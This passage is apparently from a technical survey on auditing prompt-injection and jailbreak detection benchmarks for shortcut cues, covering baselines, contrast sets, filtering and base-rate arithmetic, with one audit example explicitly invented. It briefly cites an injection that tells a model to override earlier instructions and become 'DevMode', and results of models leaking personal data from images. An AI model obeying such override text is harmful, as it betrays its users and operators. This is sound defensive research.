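Keywords can still be useful to a guard, because they take almost no compute to check and some are real evidence of an attack. WildGuard missed more harmful prompts when Tasawong and colleagues discounted keywords. Li and Liu found a similar tradeoff when they applied a standard method of reducing shortcuts to their detector. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 76.0% to 65.5%.

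Better training data can reduce false alarms with little loss of detection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* added harmless twins of attacked conversations and harmless notices formatted like injections to the training data. In applications the probes were trained on, the median false-alarm rate fell from 80% to 17% on the twins and from 98% to 11% on the notices. The new probes still flagged 96% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 98% before.

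In new applications, the new probes also raised few false alarms, but they flagged 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes. Part of this loss came from the fixed threshold, since the new probes were better at ranking these attacks above their harmless counterparts (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78). A team that changed only the training data and kept the old threshold would have missed far more of these attacks.

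A detector can also raise few false alarms while detecting injections well. In Liu's tests, a Horizon-Labs detector trained on agent-style inputs flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs at its default threshold. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82.2% of one set of AgentDojo injections.

Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only 7.0% of their DeBERTa detector's alarms would be correct, which means about 13 false alarms for every attack caught. This estimate uses the detector's low false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts. If all the harmless traffic resembled the public stress prompts, there would be about 320 false alarms for every attack caught.

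Whether a sensitive keyword rule is worth using also depends on what happens to the text it flags. The rule may be worth using if flagged text goes to a slower, more accurate second check, because a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary check. If flagged requests are blocked outright, the same rule would turn away many people who are only asking about security.

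## Testing and repairing a new benchmark

Benchmark makers could easily have found most of the artifacts described so far before release, because they already have the labels and can train simple classifiers on them in minutes.

The central step is to train a partial-input baseline on the benchmark's own test set, with cross-validation, before publishing the benchmark, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

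They tried this on VSI-Bench, which asks template-written questions about videos. A language model that saw only the text scored 24.7 out of 100 without training and 42.7 after training on the other test questions. On multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored about 25 on both VSI-Bench and MMStar, a benchmark curated to require vision. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, so testing only the untrained model would have missed most of the difference between the two benchmarks.

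### Six cues and the cheapest test for each

For a jailbreak benchmark, the restricted input is a single kind of surface cue.

| Cue | Cheapest baseline | Control that removes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts | Harmless texts that use the attacks' words |
| Grammar | The same model on part-of-speech tags or function words | The same sentence forms in both classes |
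| Length | Number of words, turns or steps as the only feature | The same distribution of lengths in both classes |
| Position | The best rule that always picks a fixed position | Positions drawn from one distribution for every category |
| Names | A lookup table from each name to its most common label | One pool of names for all categories, created before generation |
| Source | The most common label of each source or generator | Both classes from every source, rewritten in the same way |

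Auditors should also train one classifier on all the cues together, because several weak cues can predict the label well in combination. They should run the names test on the benchmark's ordinary split. If each name appears on only one side of the split, the lookup table has no entries for the names in the test set, and the auditor will miss an identity leak like AgentDrift's.

A high vocabulary score raises the question of which words are responsible. Gardner and colleagues propose a simple test in *Competency Problems*. If a word occurs in n texts and a share p̂ of them are attacks, then in a benchmark with equal classes

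z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

measures how far the word is from an even split. An audit tests every word, so the threshold has to be strict. With 2,000 different words and a 1% risk of any false alarm, z must exceed about 4.4. A word that occurs only in attacks passes that threshold once it appears in 20 texts. A word that appears in 24 attacks and six harmless texts has a z of only 3.3, so the test would not flag it. In a small benchmark, the test therefore identifies only the strongest cues, while a word counter can add up hundreds of weaker ones.

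### Why low overlap is not enough

Many benchmark makers instead check how much text the test set shares with the training set. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) did this for an October 2026 dataset of 5,233 synthetic records, each combining a user's question with a retrieved document that may contain an injection.

The test attacks overlapped little with the training data, which lacked 79.9% of their four-word sequences. Rai also compared each test attack with its nearest training attack using Jaccard similarity, the number of four-word sequences the two share divided by the number that occur in either. The average was 0.060 and the maximum 0.39, so there were no near-duplicates.

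Yet Rai acknowledges that the same attack templates occur in both sets. The generator varied the documents much more than the attacks. In the most similar pair, the same order to override earlier instructions and become "DevMode" appears once in a paper's abstract and once in a list of symptoms.

An overlap check can miss this. Suppose that every attack is 100 words long and contains the same ten-word phrase, while all its other text is new. Each attack has 97 four-word sequences, seven of which come from the phrase. About 93% of the sequences in a test attack are new, and a test attack and any training attack share only 7 of their 187 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.037. A detector that searches for the phrase would still catch every attack.

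Rai also tried a hand-written list of patterns, which caught 68.8% of the attacks and flagged 12.9% of the harmless records. Rai says this confirms that the data are not trivially separable, but a fixed list cannot learn the dataset's own phrases. Rai reports no classifier trained on the dataset's word counts, so we don't know how strong the cue is.

Another result suggests that the dataset rarely tests what it was meant to test, whether instructions in the document fit the user's question. When Rai hid the question, the trained detector's recall fell only from 99.4% to 98.7%, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The detector caught only 0.7% of 300 attacks from an outside dataset, but those documents contained false facts instead of instructions, so this failure is weak evidence that the detector relies on shortcuts. Testing on attack templates that the detector never saw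 in training would be more informative.

### An invented audit of 400 texts

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has generated 200 attacks and 200 harmless texts, each from a different seed, and wants to use them to test an existing detector. Before the audit, the team decides that a detector must beat the best simple baseline by at least five percentage points for its score to count as evidence that it detects more than wording.

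1. **Bag-of-words score.** The team trains a word counter with five-fold cross-validation. It classifies 360 of the 400 texts correctly, or 90%.
2. **Shuffled labels.** The team assigns the labels to the texts at random, retrains the word counter and scores it again, 1,000 times. Accuracy is between 45% and 55% in 95% of these runs and never comes near 90%. An average well above 50% would have pointed to a bug, such as choosing the features with the help of the test labels.
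3. **Margin.** The detector classifies 366 texts correctly, or 91.5%. It is right on 22 texts that the word counter gets wrong, and wrong on 16 that the word counter gets right. The margin is (22 − 16) / 400, or 1.5 points.
4. **Matched pairs.** The team writes 100 new pairs, each with an attack and a harmless text that share a topic, a sentence form and nearly all their words. It retrains the word counter on these pairs and scores both systems again.

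The margin needs a confidence interval. Both systems classified the same texts, so only the texts on which they disagree matter. The standard error is

√(22 + 16 − 6² / 400) / 400 = 0.0154,

which gives a 95% interval from −1.5 to +4.5 points. For AUROC, the team can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the benchmark with replacement and recomputes both scores on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this 10,000 times and draws whole groups of records from the same task, because related records are not independent evidence. A team with several texts per seed should likewise draw whole seeds.

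| Test (invented) | Word counter | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts classified correctly | 90% | 91.5% |
| Pairs in which the attack scores higher | 54% (44–63%) | 81% (72–87%) |
| Pairs with both texts classified correctly | 12% | 44% |

The word counter now ranks the two texts in a pair no better than chance, while the detector does clearly better than chance. The detector had therefore learned something beyond word counts, which the original texts could not show. It still misclassifies at least one text in 56 of the 100 pairs, so its earlier score of 91.5% greatly overstated how well it handles cases like these.

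Both members of a pair must stay in the same fold. Otherwise the word counter trains on a text almost identical to the test text but with the opposite label. Its score can then fall below chance, which makes the pairs seem to have fewer surface cues than they do.

### Three verdicts and the evidence for them

The results of such an audit can justify one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Best baseline against shuffled labels | Detector's margin over that baseline | Invented example |
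|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the artifact | Clearly above their range | Whole interval below the limit set in advance | 90% against 91.5%, margin −1.5 to 4.5 points |
| Contains a shortcut, use unknown | Clearly above their range | Whole interval above the limit | 70% against 92%, margin 17 to 27 points |
| No shortcut found by these tests | Within their range | Not needed | Best of six baselines 54%, shuffled runs up to 56% |

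If the interval for the margin includes the limit, the safer verdict is "contains a shortcut, use unknown" until the team has more data. For the last row, the team ran all six baselines on every shuffled copy and kept the best score from each copy. The highest of six chance scores is usually above 50%, so the limit for a single baseline would be too strict.

As with partial-input baselines, calling a benchmark "solved by the artifact" describes the benchmark, not any particular detector. *Auditing Failure Attribution* gives an unusually clear example. It examined 311 records of an agent playing text games. The benchmark's makers had inserted an error into each record, and a judge had to find the faulty step. In 310 records, the agent's written reasoning stopped at that step, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time.

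GPT-4.1 found only 58.8% of the errors, so it evidently wasn't using this rule. Small models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found at least 99.7%. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which moved the cue and left the error in place. The two untuned judges tested lost 4 and 9 points, while the fine-tuned ones lost between 31 and 99, so only the fine-tuned models had come to depend on the cue.

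Accuracy was the right measure here. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, so counting only those moves would have missed the dependence.

Models also rely on some cues more than others. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted cues in film reviews and fine-tuned small models to classify the reviews as positive or negative. When capital letters gave away the label in 99% of the training reviews, Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on reviews without the cue fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. When the cue was a speaker label, accuracy fell only to 84.2%, although a probe could easily detect the speaker label in the model's activations. Llama 3.2 1B relied on the speaker label more heavily than Gemma did, so the cue alone doesn't determine how strongly a model will rely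 on it.

The third verdict has to include the words "by these tests" because two parts of a text can give away the label together when neither does so alone, as Feng and colleagues showed with their code words.

### How evenly to balance the words

Under Gardner and colleagues' standard, a benchmark's makers should keep repairing it until the z-test flags no word. But some words really do accompany harm, as discussed in the first section. The test flags "bomb" as readily as "DAN", so a person still has to decide what to do about each flagged word.

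A benchmark can include two test sets. In a balanced set, every alarming word is about equally common in attacks and harmless texts, so the score measures whether a detector understands how the word is used. A set with realistic word frequencies measures how the detector would perform as a filter, where the word "bomb" is legitimate evidence of an attack. Publishing the lexical floor for both sets would keep readers from mistaking a good filter score for evidence of understanding.

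Balancing words across labels doesn't remove every word cue either. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, when the adjective and the negation are both perfectly balanced, neither predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. A classifier that counts word pairs could learn some of these combinations.

### Matched pairs and contrast sets

The main method for matching vocabulary comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). Experts make a small change to an existing test example, normally one that reverses the correct label. The original and its altered versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is *consistent* on the set only if it classifies every version correctly.

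For a jailbreak benchmark, "Write an email that persuades my colleague to reveal her password" could become "Write an email that persuades my colleague never to reveal her password". The harmful request and the harmless one have the same form and topic and differ by one word.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, a BERT model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the altered ones, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. People did about equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so greater difficulty doesn't seem to explain the model's drop. For most datasets, each change took an expert one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Changes for a grammar task took 15 minutes each.

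The experts worked without looking at any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the examples to one model's weaknesses. They also stress that a contrast set can reveal a model's failures but can't prove that it has none, because nobody can write every relevant variation.

Later work has tested the method and found two weaknesses. One concerns how often the changes reverse the label. Suppose that a share p of the texts with a certain word are attacks, and that a change reverses the label with probability s but leaves the word in place. Among the altered texts, the share of attacks is then

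p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

If p is 0.8 and half the changes reverse the label, the share becomes 0.5. If every change reverses it, the share becomes 0.2, and the word predicts the opposite label as well as it predicted the original one. *Competency Problems* found this pattern in real data. In a set of yes-or-no questions with a median s of 0.43, almost no word in the altered questions predicted the answer. In the film reviews, where every change reversed the label, about as many words predicted the label in the altered texts as in the originals.

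Publishing the originals together with the altered texts solves this problem for words that both versions share, since 0.8 and 0.2 average to 0.5. It doesn't help with words that the alteration introduces. If every harmless twin contains "never", that word becomes a perfect cue. Schwarz's word counter, which did well on matched pairs after training on other pairs, probably relied on many such small differences.

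The other weakness is that a change meant to flip the label can also make the example harder. Joshi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where one sentence does not follow from the other. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from its own benchmark but only 56.2% from a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set also required the model to understand passive sentences and words such as "probably", which were rare in its training data. A fall in accuracy on matched pairs therefore doesn't by itself show how much a model relies on a cue. Having people classify the pairs too is a useful check.

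A newer variant in Rai's dataset has 120 pairs in which the same sentence appears in a harmless document and in an attack. Rai's detector classified both versions correctly in 75.0% of the pairs. A detector that can't see the user's question still reads the whole document, and one such detector classified both versions correctly in 54.2% of the pairs, so the text around the shared sentence must often give away the label. This contradicts Rai's argument that such a detector must give the shared sentence the same verdict both times. Running Rai's detector without the question would show how much of its 75.0% depends on seeing the question. The crossed design that Sadhu and colleagues used for compliance rules goes further, because each text appears once with each label.

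### Filtering out the easy texts

A team that can't rewrite its texts can delete the ones that give themselves away. The best-known method is AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed and tested on several large datasets. It works in rounds:

1. Split the data at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and test it on the other.
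2. For each example, calculate how often the classifiers got it right when it was in the test part.
3. Delete the examples with the highest scores and start again with the rest. Stop when no score is above a chosen threshold or the dataset has reached its minimum size.

Filtering SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset from the earlier section on partial inputs, lowered a RoBERTa model's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. A model trained on a random subset of the same size reached 88.3%, so most of the drop was not due to the smaller dataset.

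Filtering removed most of the training set, cutting it from 550,000 examples to 92,000. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. Filtering also left part of the artifact in place. A model given only the hypothesis was still right 48.5% of the time, down from 72.0% but well above the third expected from guessing among three equally common labels.

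The damage could be worse in a jailbreak benchmark. AFLite's classifiers use features of the whole text, so they can't distinguish an attack that is easy to classify because of a stock phrase from one that is easy because it openly asks for something dangerous. The filter would delete both, leaving attacks that are unusually subtle.

Brown and colleagues adapted the method to avoid this. Their version, *Iterative Bias Pruning*, scores each question with a classifier without access to the image or video, so it targets questions that people shouldn't be able to answer from the text. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be a filter that uses only length, names, source or function words.

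They also compare every filter with random deletion of the same number of questions. After hand-written filters removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, one fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores, which reflects the model's use of the video, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random deletion left the gap at 12.4, and the automatic method widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7.

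However, the filters changed what the benchmark measures. They deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the result as a separate benchmark. A smaller test is also less precise. Deleting 54% of the 400 texts in the invented audit would leave 184 and widen the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% from about ±5 to ±7 percentage points.

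Examples can be weighted instead of deleted. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, estimated how well the hypothesis alone predicted each example's label, and gave less weight in training to examples where it predicted the label well. With one setting, accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.0% to 78.9%, while accuracy on two datasets built differently rose by less than one point each. The weights become unstable when the estimated probability of the correct label is close to zero, so the method needs a smoothing term.

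### Several generators and stricter splits

Using several generator models should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks on the benchmark. *Competency Problems* analyses the same idea for human writers. Their individual habits tend to cancel out, but the habits they share remain, including those that come from common instructions. Likewise, five language models given the same prompt and worked example may all copy the example's $5,000.

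The team should therefore vary the instructions and examples as well as the models. Gardner and colleagues suggest giving writers randomly chosen words to include. This would also work for language models if the words for both classes come from the same list. Every generator must write both classes, because if one model writes the attacks and another writes the harmless texts, differences between the models' writing can reveal the label.

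Splitting the data by template or generator tests whether a detector depends on particular ones, but it does not remove any cues from the texts. If the detector scores much higher on a random split than on unseen templates, this suggests that it memorised templates. However, as with leaving out a whole dataset, the held-out part may also contain unfamiliar attacks, which could lower the score too. Splitting this way also makes the training set smaller and less varied.

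No such split removes a cue that all the generators share, and the cue can even predict labels in another dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone. Its AUROC was about 0.63 on both MultiNLI, where crowd workers also wrote the hypotheses, and SICK, where sentences were paired automatically. It was 0.51, close to chance, on another automatically paired dataset. A good score on an independent dataset is therefore weaker evidence against a shortcut than it seems.

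### Comparing synthetic results with real material

None of these tests shows whether the synthetic texts resemble what a deployed system will receive. In *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked this for a benchmark of models that read images. They generated 500 pictures of sticky notes with invented passwords, phone numbers and other personal data, and asked four models to read the notes aloud. They then repeated the test with a system prompt that told the models to protect such data.

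Gemini 3 Flash disclosed the data in 60.6% of the synthetic images with or without the prompt. On 24 real screenshots, the prompt reduced disclosure from 50% to zero, and it also reduced disclosure to zero when the researchers supplied the data as plain text. They conclude that the prompt's failure was specific to the sticky-note template.

Zero disclosures in 24 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. That is far below 60.6%, so the small sample doesn't explain the contrast. But the real images included emails, forms and chat messages, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. The two synthetic rates are also identical to the decimal, so that run is worth repeating to confirm that the prompt was applied.

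The synthetic images better predicted how the models ranked without the prompt. Grok-4 disclosed the least and GPT-5.2 the second least on both kinds of image. Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash disclosed the most, but their order differed between the two kinds.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* found a similar split between artificial and natural cases in a benchmark of agent failures. GPT-4.1 and a word counter that read one turn at a time each located 82 of 163 errors. The word counter was better on errors the benchmark's makers inserted (65.7% against 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 was much better on errors agents made on their own (54.5% against 20.0%). The tie depended on the mix of errors, about two thirds of which were inserted. The two kinds of error also came from different types of task, which may explain part of the difference.

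A team should therefore report results on real cases separately, even if it has only a few. The number of cases it needs depends on the claim it wants to make. If a detector or defence has no failures in n real cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its failure rate, as calculated in *VisualLeakBench*, is 3.84 / (n + 3.84). This falls below 5% with 73 cases and below 1% with about 380.
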